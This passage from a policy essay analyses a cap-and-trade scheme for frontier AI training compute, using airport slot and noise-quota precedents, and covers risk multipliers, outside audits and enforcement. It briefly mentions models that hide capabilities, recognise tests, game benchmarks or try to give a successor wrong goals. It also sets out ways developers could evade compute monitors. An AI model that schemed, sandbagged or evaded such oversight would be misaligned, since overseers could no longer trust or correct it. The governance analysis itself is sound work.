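The most direct remedy is to make the yearly auction's newcomer lot big enough for a frontier developer. After withdrawing 10% of permits in the first year, the regulator could offer one newcomer 8% of the cap and auction the other 2%. If incumbents lost another 10% of their remaining permits each year, a total of 27% of the cap would be available by the third year, enough for three 8% blocks.

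Each block should last at least three years, because a developer that could train only one model would struggle to attract staff or money. The block should then shrink gradually so that the newcomer does not lose its support all at once, which is what happens to a growing airline. The newcomer could bid in the ordinary auctions to replace the compute it lost.

The regulator would have to choose among applicants. An auction limited to newcomers would favour those with rich backers, while a lottery would attract companies with no real plan. It seems best to require a licence application and proof that the developer can get chips, then auction the block among those that qualify. Treating each corporate group as one bidder would keep out start-ups that an incumbent controls, but the regulator should also look closely at any start-up that depends on an incumbent for most of its money or chips.

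Resale needs a limit as well. Otherwise, a newcomer might apply for a block only to sell it to OpenAI the next day. The Department for Transport has considered restrictions on newly allocated slots, and a compute regulator could let newcomers return a block to the pool but not sell it to a large incumbent. If no suitable applicant came forward, the block could lapse for the year, as other unsold permits do.

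A limit on how much one developer may hold could free up blocks faster. If permits followed Epoch AI's estimates, a limit of 20% would take 8% of the cap from OpenAI and 6% from Google DeepMind, almost enough for two newcomers. But without a block reserved for newcomers, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI could buy most of what those two gave up.

The regulator could also exempt small developers from permits, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted small chip orders. The threshold is hard to set. If the regulator exempted developers that used less than 10^26 FLOP a year, a hundred of them could add 10^28 FLOP, about a quarter of the cap. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a hundred developers would add less than 3% of the cap, but none could come near a frontier run. An exemption would therefore protect ordinary research but do little to create competitors. It should apply to whole corporate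 groups, or incumbents would use it much as the big airlines used small jets at LaGuardia. The regulator would also have to watch for developers that split a run to stay under the threshold.

### Public compute

Governments already give away some compute, usually after experts review applicants' plans for it. The United States launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with computers and cloud credits from federal agencies and companies. At that stage it offered the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, mainly to academic researchers.

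The EU had chosen 19 sites by October 2025 for its "AI factories", centres that give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. Small firms and start-ups get time free. One centre uses JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class. The EU also plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The table compares these with the newcomer's needs, assuming every machine runs all year at 40% of its peak speed and a gigafactory chip equals 2.5 H100s.

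| Amount of compute | FLOP a year | Share of the example cap |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's frontier run and experiments | 3 × 10^27 | 8% |
| One start-up's share of a 5% reserve split 20 ways | 1 × 10^26 | 0.25% |
| NAIRR pilot in 2024, all users together | 6 × 10^25 | 0.2% |
| JUPITER, all users together | 3 × 10^26 | 0.8% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 3 × 10^27 | 8% |

A single developer would need all of JUPITER for about ten years, or an entire gigafactory for one year, but these programmes divide their machines among many projects. Applicants for the AI factories' "fast lane" could ask for up to 50,000 GPU hours, enough to run about 23 chips for three months. Such awards are valuable for research, including safety research, but they will not produce a rival to OpenAI.

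A government could award a gigafactory's entire output to one company, along with enough permits to use it. That would spend billions of dollars of public money on a single developer, and reviewers who are good at judging scientific proposals might be poor at judging companies. But they could reward something an auction ignores, such as a convincing safety plan. Public machines would have to count towards the cap in any case, or a government that wanted a national champion could get around its own limit.

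### Would more developers mean more risk?

Some supporters of a cap would rather not help newcomers. A sixth frontier developer might lead the others to cut testing short for fear of being overtaken. It could also have an accident or let criminals steal its model. If each developer had an independent 3% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be 14% with five developers, 17% with six and 26% with ten. Voluntary pauses would also become harder, because a developer that paused could fall behind more rivals.

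A fixed cap weakens this objection because the newcomer's compute comes out of the incumbents' shares. The industry does not train more in total, and each developer may train fewer or smaller models. The 3% in the calculation might then fall for everyone, but it might also be much higher for a newcomer with little experience and impatient investors.

Concentration has its own dangers. If two or three companies controlled the most capable models, a government that relied on them would find it hard to suspend one, however badly the company behaved. A flaw in one company's training methods would affect more of the economy. The people in charge would have great power and few competitors able to check it. Rivals can also find each other's mistakes, and a monopolist would have no rival to do this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results.

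Airports are little help with this question, because a new airline at Heathrow does not make its competitors' planes more dangerous. Going from five developers to six or seven probably matters less than how careful each of them is. Going from five to 30 would matter more, because a regulator could not supervise them all closely. That is a reason to prefer a few full-size blocks for licensed newcomers, and to leave a block empty in a year when no applicant seems ready.

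## How can safety conditions be attached to a permit?

A regulator should require developers to hold a safety licence before they use any permit, and should suspend a developer's training if it breaks the licence's terms. The regulator could also require riskier developers to hold more permits for the same compute. That would reward care, but nobody can yet score risk well enough to base decisions about large amounts of compute on it.

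### The certificate and the slot

An aviation authority gives an airline an operating certificate if it considers the airline fit to fly after checking its maintenance, crew training and procedures. Holding many slots doesn't make up for a failed inspection, and a slot coordinator who privately thinks an airline is careless can't give it worse slots for that reason. Inspectors can ground an airline without first deciding who gets its landing times.

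Separating a developer's licence from its permits would bring the same benefits and also make each decision easier to challenge. A developer could ask which standard it missed if it were refused a licence, or check how its share was calculated if it got too few permits.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Aviation authorities certify both the airline and each type of aircraft. A compute regulator would probably have to certify both developers and training runs, because a well-run developer can still start a dangerous one.

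### A privilege that banks lend against

The FAA called slots operating privileges, not property, and numbered them by lottery so that everyone knew the order in which it would take them back. In practice its control was limited. The agency took slots at O'Hare from U.S. airlines to make room for international flights, but Congress restricted the practice in the 1990s.

Airlines and banks came to treat slots as assets. Virgin Atlantic, for example, borrowed against its Heathrow slots. By 2026 even the Civil Aviation Authority was considering studies of slot prices as evidence in a decision about the early costs of expanding Heathrow.

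Banks that lent against compute permits would resist suspensions as well as cuts to the cap, because a suspension could put the loan in default and the developer at risk of bankruptcy. Calling the permit a "privilege" would help the regulator in court, but a minister worried about the bank might stop the case from reaching court.

Short permits protect safety conditions better than careful wording does, because a lender has little reason to defend a permit that expires in 18 months. The law could also forbid developers to pledge permits as collateral, and state that the government owes no compensation for suspending one.

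### London's night noise budget

At London's airports, a night flight that causes more harm uses more of the allowance. The British government limits flights at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted between 23:30 and 06:00. Each aircraft type has a quota count for take-off and another for landing. The counts are based on the noise levels in its international certification, according to the UK government's *Night flight restrictions at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted airports* (2020). They double with every three-decibel increase, which roughly doubles the sound energy. The table shows how Heathrow Airport's *Local Rule 1 Heathrow Night Movement Quota and Allocation Procedures* (2026) applies them.

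| Certified noise (decibels) | Quota count | Status between 23:30 and 06:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 81 | 0 | Airlines can schedule it |
| 81–83.9 | 0.125 | Airlines can schedule it |
| 84–86.9 | 0.25 | Airlines can schedule it |
| 87–89.9 | 0.5 | Airlines can schedule it |
| 90–92.9 | 1 | Airlines can schedule it |
| 93–95.9 | 2 | Airlines can schedule it |
| 96–98.9 | 4 | Unscheduled flights only, with authorisation |
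| 99–101.9 | 8 | Banned |
| Above 101.9 | 16 | Banned |

A departing Boeing 747-400 has a count of 4, so it uses as much noise quota as eight aircraft with a count of 0.5. The loudest aircraft are banned at night, however much quota an airline has.

Heathrow also limits both night flights and noise, with a summer cap of 3,250 flights and 2,735 noise quota points. If every flight used 1 point, the noise quota would run out after 2,735 flights. If every flight used 0.5 points, the quota would cover 5,470 flights, but the flight cap would still allow only 3,250. Both limits are reached together when flights use an average of 0.84 points.

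The flight limit once excluded the quietest aircraft. The UK government's *Night flight restrictions at the designated airports 2017 2022 impact assessment* warned that airlines could in theory fly an unlimited number of aircraft with a noise count of zero. The government preferred to include these aircraft in the limit and raise Stansted's limit by the number of such flights already operating there. It also wanted to cut the noise quotas at Heathrow and Gatwick to about what airlines were using, because an airline with spare quota has little reason to fly quieter aircraft.

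A limit on total noise also doesn't control when the noise happens. At Stansted, a planning inspector had set a noise limit for the eight hours from 23:00 to 07:00. The Department for Transport's *Night Flight Restrictions at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted from October 2025* (2024) kept the separate flight limit for the core hours, partly because airlines could otherwise have moved flights from the edges of the night into the middle. A yearly compute cap has a similar gap, since a developer could put its whole allowance into one run. If the largest runs are the most dangerous, the licence should limit their size.

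Noise quotas do little for newcomers. At Heathrow, airlines with historic night flights first get quota for their predicted use. The airport and its coordinator then distribute what is left, and requests for new flights come last, behind incumbents that want extra quota for larger aircraft.

No one has settled how much harm a point of noise quota does, either. Residents told the Department for Transport that one flight at 04:30 can ruin a night's sleep. The department had commissioned a study of night noise, but the results were late, so it kept the limits unchanged until October 2028. The risk from an AI developer is far harder to measure than aircraft noise.

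### Christoph's risk multiplier

The tradable compute permits that Christoph proposes would work in a similar way, though only for training runs the regulator considers high-stakes. The regulator would use independent evaluations to give each developer a risk multiplier:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

A developer using 10 units of compute would need 8 permits with a multiplier of 0.8, and 15 with a multiplier of 1.5. Christoph does not suggest values for the multiplier but says that stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse should reduce the number of permits a developer needs, so safety work would save money.

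In permit trading and auctions, a careless developer can outbid a careful one. A safety multiplier on the number of permits required per unit of compute would help. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 could use 1.25 units of compute per permit, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.25 could use only 0.8 units. If a unit is worth $45 million to both, the careful developer would pay up to about $56 million for a permit and the careless one up to $36 million.

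The discount would have to be large, though. A developer that spends a fifth of its compute on monitoring has only 0.8 units of each unit left for other work. If its multiplier is 0.8 and its rival's is 1, the two get the same amount of other work from each permit, so the discount only offsets the monitoring. With a 5% discount, the developer would get much less other work from each permit than its rival.

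Developers would also spend money to influence the score. If a developer using 30 units of compute lowered its multiplier from 1.2 to 1, it would need six fewer permits, worth $270 million a year at $45 million each. It would spend some money on better safeguards and some on consultants to argue for a lower multiplier. An airline has fewer options because it can't dispute the noise level on an aircraft's certificate.

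### Why 100 permits can cover 125 units

Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8. Total compute is then

100 / 0.8 = 125

units. At 0.5 it would be 200. Each developer has become safer on paper, and the industry trains more than it would have with no multiplier at all.

The scheme is meant to allow more compute at the same risk, but 125 units at 0.8 carry the same risk as 100 units at 1 only if the scores are right and risk rises in proportion to compute. If the safeguards make no real difference, the industry's risk has gone up by a quarter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Multiplying compute by an uncertain score may not make it a better proxy.

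A second, unweighted limit, like the one on flights, could solve this problem but would make permits almost worthless. If the regulator also capped total compute at 100 units, developers with a multiplier of 0.8 would need only 80 of the 100 permits between them. With 20 permits to spare, a developer could let its safeguards slip at almost no cost. The government faced much the same problem with unused noise quota.

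A simpler rule would be never to set a multiplier below 1. Then 100 permits could never cover more than 100 units, so the number of permits would act as the unweighted limit. A developer with 20 permits would get 20 units at a multiplier of 1 and 16 at 1.25. Permits would stay scarce however careful the industry became, so any developer whose multiplier rose would still lose compute.

Dividing each score by the industry average would also hold the total steady. But one developer's improvement would then raise everyone else's multiplier, so a developer that invented a good safeguard would have a reason to keep it secret.

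Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules, which require a bank to hold more capital against riskier assets. That precedent is not entirely encouraging, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks had built up large holdings that the rules treated as safe, and some turned out to be risky. Regulators later added a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total exposure relative to its capital, regardless of how risky the rules consider its assets.

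A multiplier could also undo the help a regulator gives to newcomers, who have no safety record. An 8% block of permits, enough in the earlier example for a frontier run and its experiments, would cover only 5.3% of the cap at a multiplier of 1.5. The regulator would have to offer 12% instead. Giving every newcomer a multiplier of 1 would avoid this, but would treat an untested developer as well as the most careful incumbent.

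### A gate, a price or a suspension

Safety can be a condition of eligibility for a permit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes letting only developers that submit to oversight train risky frontier systems. A regulator could also impose continuing duties and suspend developers that break them.

| Design | What the regulator must judge | Reward for exceeding the minimum | Compute at stake |
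|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Whether the developer meets a minimum standard | None | All of it |
| Risk multiplier | How risky the developer is | More compute per permit | A fraction |
| Continuing duty | Whether the developer has broken a condition | Lower chance of a suspension | All or part, for a time |

An eligibility test is the least work for the regulator, which only has to decide whether a developer passes. But it must decide before the training run, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Once a developer has passed, it also has little reason to improve its safety.

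A continuing duty covers what happens after the permit is issued, provided the regulator is willing to enforce it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* points out that control over cloud computing would let a government limit the amount of compute and suspend access at any time. Developers that rent their chips would therefore be fairly easy to cut off. Doing so would be politically difficult, because shutting down OpenAI's computers would leave hundreds of millions of users without service.

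A suspension should stop frontier training but let the developer keep serving customers, unless the model those customers use is itself dangerous. The developer could then keep earning money from its chips, and the regulator would find it easier to impose a suspension. For a smaller breach, the regulator could stop a single training run.

The suspended compute should stay unused, as in a voluntary safety pause. If it went to the other developers, they would gain from every suspension and would probably ask for more of them. After a year, say, the permits could go to the pool, so a developer that never fixes the problem doesn't keep them forever.

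The burden of proof matters as much as the penalty. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) records safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's draft bill would set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's development or deployment. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Aviation authorities apply a lower bar. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, before investigators had finished. A compute regulator should be able to suspend a run on reasonable suspicion, with a quick appeal for the developer.

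### Limiting risk instead of compute

The AI Futures Project, which proposed the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, would ideally limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and might require each company's average to stay below about 1% a month.

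Three companies at 1% a month would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormously high, and compares it with the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It chose its own figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone, assuming that a full-speed race would have a 75% chance of ending in AI takeover. Readers who think those odds are far too pessimistic would want a much lower limit.

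The argument for assessing risk is that compute rules slow development at the wrong time. The group estimates that a compute limit set at a constant percentage would add most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk limit would slow development most when they become dangerous. A risk limit would also reward responses other than slowing down. A company that catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals should withdraw the model, but a compute limit gives it no particular reason to do so. Under a risk limit, companies might even agree to use a safer method that needed ten times as much compute.

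But companies would press the assessors for good marks, and a badly run system could displace cruder rules that are harder to game. Risk assessments are also more open to political abuse than a uniform percentage. A company could bribe an official under either system, but the AI Futures Project thinks bribery would be easier to catch under compute rules, because using compute for a forbidden purpose is a clear breach, while a biased judgement is very hard to prove.

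A multiplier would be a convenient tool for such abuse, because raising it from 1 to 1.25 takes away a fifth of a developer's compute without the publicity of a ban. A government might well hold a grudge against a developer. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei lists Anthropic's clash with the Department of War among the company's costly decisions of the past year. Averaging several assessors' scores, with the same weights for every company, would help prevent abuse. The regulator should also publish its reasons and change scores only on fixed dates, using its suspension power for emergencies.

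### Testing a score on Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has reviewed several of them. The reviews are good evidence of how well outsiders could score a developer today.

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed for METR that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently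 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That reasoning is awkward for a multiplier meant to reward safeguards, because a developer with weak models and poor safeguards would score well, while a careful developer's score would get worse as its models improved. "Low" would also have to become a number, and the AI Futures Project notes that METR's own report on frontier risk contains no numerical estimates. At 20 units of compute, the difference between a multiplier of 1 and one of 1.1 is two permits, or $90 million a year at the earlier price.

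Anthropic's report also covered its models only up to 15 July, and the review came 14 weeks later. A 90-day training run that began on 15 July would have finished before the review appeared. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that scored developers on published documents would have scored Anthropic too generously.

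Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a further review in November, but this better access did not settle matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Rivals who lost permits because of a score would find that score hard to check.

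Documented safeguards may also not be running. Anthropic has classifiers that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not cover 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. An evaluator who gave credit for the classifiers during those 11 months would have overestimated Anthropic's safeguards.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. An aircraft, by contrast, makes the same noise whether or not anyone is measuring it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, writes that companies' alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may simply have taught the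 models to do well on them. Cotra thinks companies' claims are still too imprecise to verify and wants evaluators to focus on producing and publishing evidence.

A multiplier could make that evidence scarcer. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers in its own report, and a company that expected to lose permits for disclosing such a gap might write a vaguer report. Aviation regulators address this problem by generally not penalizing pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A compute regulator could similarly penalize a developer little or not at all for a failing it reports and fixes, and much more for one that inspectors find.

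The assessors' independence is another weak point. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed the ties, and it does criticize Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. But Anthropic lost no compute as a result. If hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the next review, the regulator should choose and pay the assessors, and the law should guarantee their access.

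For now, a multiplier should depend only on things an inspector can check, such as whether the classifiers cover all traffic or whether monitoring extends to models in use inside the company. Two values would be enough at first, perhaps 1 for a developer that passes every check and 1.25 for one with a failing too minor for a suspension. Meanwhile, the regulator could have several teams separately score each developer's overall risk, without the scores affecting any permits. If the teams regularly arrived at similar scores, the regulator would have some reason to add finer steps to the multiplier, though the teams could still all be wrong in the same direction.

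## Can a cap on compute be measured and enforced?

A government could already measure fairly well how much compute the leading developers use. Determining how much of that compute went into developing new models would be much harder. Even a perfectly enforced cap would limit capabilities less as algorithms improved. On the latest estimate, the cap would have to fall by about 60% a year to hold capabilities where they are.

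### How coordinators catch an airline

A slot coordinator compares the slots it gave out with the airport's record of actual flights. The slot time is when the aircraft reaches or leaves its parking stand, and ACL expects it to match the time on the passenger's ticket. A passenger flight that runs late on the day doesn't need a new slot, but a private jet delayed by more than two hours does. A late crew does not normally excuse planning to miss a slot, though an unexpected motorway closure can.

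If the records don't match, the coordinator asks the airline to explain. Repeated and intentional misuse can lead to a warning, a fine or the loss of the series of slots. Britain, Ireland, Dubai and Poland have such sanction schemes. Sydney's rules are broader, and simply failing to use a slot can count as misuse.

The use of airport slots is easy to monitor because aircraft are very hard to hide. Air traffic controllers track them, passengers hold tickets for them, and an airline can use a Heathrow slot only at Heathrow. Compute, by contrast, is not tied to one place, and hardly anyone outside a company can see what the company uses it for.

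The coordinator has to be independent because it decides which explanations to accept. At many European airports the national airline used to coordinate slots, so a newcomer had to ask its largest competitor for them. European law has required coordinators to act independently since 1993. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Portugal had not complied. Its coordinator was a division of the company that ran the airports, and the court objected to both the coordinator's place in that company and its funding.

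### Counting the chips

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records for AI regulators and, in some cases, enforce the rules by cutting customers off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so the records would cover most of what they use. A regulator could also use them to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, because each chip can perform only so many operations a second.

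Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run their own data centres, so they would be reporting their own compute use. Cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest in reporting their customers' use, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Airlines, by contrast, don't own the radar that tracks their competitors. A compute regulator would therefore need to check the reports against chip purchases, electricity bills and its own inspections.

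Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Ansari rated 20 possible checks and controls in April 2026, including these:

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Misses chips that developers own | Usable now |
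| Site inspections | What hardware is there | Takes many inspectors | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Says little about its purpose | Usable now for rough estimates |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like training | Little testing against deliberate evasion | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Customer identity checks | Who is behind an account | Customers can spread work among providers | Near-term |
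| Chip registry | Who owns each chip, from factory to scrapyard | Needs chipmakers and buyers to take part | Near-term |
| Proof of training | Whether a run matched its description | No efficient, secure method yet | Needs research |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it performed | No working prototype | Needs research |

### Splitting a run into small pieces

A threshold gives a developer a reason to split a large training run, much as a money launderer splits a large deposit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how this might be done. The developer could train in stages, passing the half-trained model from one cloud account to the next, or run the pieces at the same time in accounts that exchange updates. It could also disguise training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

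One method flags any job that is large enough, fast enough or tightly networked enough to be part of a training run, then adds up each customer's flagged jobs across all cloud companies. To catch the pieces of a 10^26 FLOP run, cloud companies would flag jobs as small as 10^24 FLOP. Adding fake activity to disguise a job doesn't help a developer much, because the job still has to do the computation it needs.

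Seferis and Fist's method works only if cloud companies know who their customers are and report large jobs to a single body. They think this is practical because fewer than ten companies can host a frontier run. The method would fail if the pieces of a model could train almost independently, exchanging very little data. Researchers have tried this kind of training with small models, but no one knows whether it would work for frontier models.

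Splitting a training run into smaller ones is less useful for evading a cap than for evading a threshold. If every FLOP needs a permit, ten small runs need as many permits as one large run of the same total size. An exemption for small developers would make splitting useful again. If it covered developers using up to 10^25 FLOP a year, a developer could split a 10^27 FLOP run among 100 front companies, unless cloud companies found out who really owned each customer, as banks are supposed to do.

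### Training across distant sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates constantly, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods let separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. Ansari mentions one run whose sites synchronised every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

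*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. New chips are much easier to track, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

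Electricity records could reveal some of the smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that even 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. They would also run day and night, which is unusual for a business. Only six of the 796 large buildings in one sample had such steady demand. Utilities have found sites of this size before. British Columbia's power company used meters on its local lines to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

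A site hidden behind a factory's meter would not stand out like this. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the authorities would need roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. That number is high, but not absurd for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

A leading developer would gain little from hidden sites and would risk its licence by using them. Parshall estimates that 10^27 FLOP over two years would take about 20,000 H100s running constantly, which is just over 1% of the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Hidden sites are a more serious problem when the cheat is a government, or a company that isn't allowed to train at all. A licensed developer could cheat more easily by misreporting what its known chips are doing.

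### When training looks like serving customers

Generating synthetic training data and running a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning both take the same kind of computation as answering customers. A developer could therefore record much of its development as inference, which would not need a permit.

Power sensors are getting better at detecting ordinary training. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for them. By October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) had tested a method on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Using a meter for the whole building, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute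 to train an equally good model.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, then measured the current going into the chips themselves. The monitor learned the current patterns of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if an operator secretly trains while the monitor is learning, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if 100,000 sensors each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day.

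Better sensors may not solve the reinforcement learning problem, because they detect the electrical pattern of training and would presumably classify a model's practice attempts as inference. An inspector also needs to know where the output goes, since answers to customers leave the data centre while practice attempts mostly feed back into training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is still only schematic. With such a record, an auditor could compare the traffic to customers with the compute a developer said it had used to serve them.

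On-chip metering would not settle this either, since it counts operations without showing what they were for. It is also years away. H100s already have performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that proper meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began now, enough chips would have them by mid-2032 at the earliest.

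For now, resident auditors are the best method. They could read the instructions for a job, see where its results were stored and ask the engineers what it was for. The AI Futures Project thinks protected whistleblowers might even be enough if penalties were harsh. It suggests vetting auditors in advance. It also suggests letting AI systems help them, because a company can wipe an AI system's memory afterwards to protect its secrets. The auditors would need a simple rule, such as counting any compute whose output helps to train or test a model. A developer could still argue about borderline cases, but to hide a whole reinforcement learning run it would have to lie to auditors working in its own offices.

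### Moving the work abroad

Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. A national cap can limit this by applying to the developer instead of the data center. An American company would then need American permits for a run in Norway, and auditors inside the company could find that run in the same records as its domestic runs.

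Chips could also report their location. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It would help to find smuggled chips, but a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

None of this applies to a foreign developer, or to an American one that moves its headquarters and staff abroad. The United States could refuse to export chips to such a company, but that only works while other countries cannot make equally good chips.

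### What breaking the cap should cost

Fines would have to be much larger than at airports. If a developer gained $45 million by using a unit of compute without a permit and had a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of less than $90 million would be worth risking.

A fine isn't enough of a penalty for training a model without permits, because the developer would still have the model. An illegal training run could put it ahead of its rivals for a year, whereas an airline gains little lasting advantage from landing without a slot. The regulator should also be able to stop the developer from using or selling the model, and to take permits away from it the next year. Honest counting errors should be treated more mildly.

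### How fast the cap would have to fall

Better algorithms get more out of the same compute each year, while a runway's capacity hardly changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four studies to give the most recent estimate of this gain, about 2.5 times a year. That matches the nine-month doubling time used earlier.

To hold capability level, the regulator would have to divide the cap by the same factor each year. If g is the yearly gain and C the starting cap, the cap after t years is

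C / g^t

With a gain of 2.5 times a year, the cap would fall to 40% of its original size after one year and 6% after three. Other estimates of the gain are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6 times a year.

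| Estimate | Gain a year | Cut needed each year | Cap left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 times | 34% | 28% |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 times | 60% | 6% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 71% | 2% |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 times | 83% | 0.5% |
| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5 times | 87% | 0.2% |

These numbers are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times, mainly because they had only three families of models to estimate how much extra compute helps. Tadepalli's figure is based partly on the cost of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

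A tight cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. AI systems are doing more of the research, though, which could offset this. Tadepalli simulated AI research with a fixed amount of compute and human labour, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, but a regulator could hardly rely on a fixed cap to keep progress steady. A single rate of progress might not suit every developer either, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found much larger efficiency gains at large scales than at small ones.

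A constant cap would still slow progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a 2.5-fold annual gain from better algorithms, this makes effective compute grow 12.5-fold a year, doubling every 3.3 months. If compute were held constant, effective compute would double every nine months. A government that wanted to slow progress rather than halt it might be satisfied with that.

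If the regulator wants to keep capability constant, the yearly 10% withdrawal suggested earlier is far too small. If permits were percentages of the cap, a developer with 8% would have 60% fewer FLOP after a 60% cut to the cap, but it could still train as good a model as before if algorithms improved as expected.

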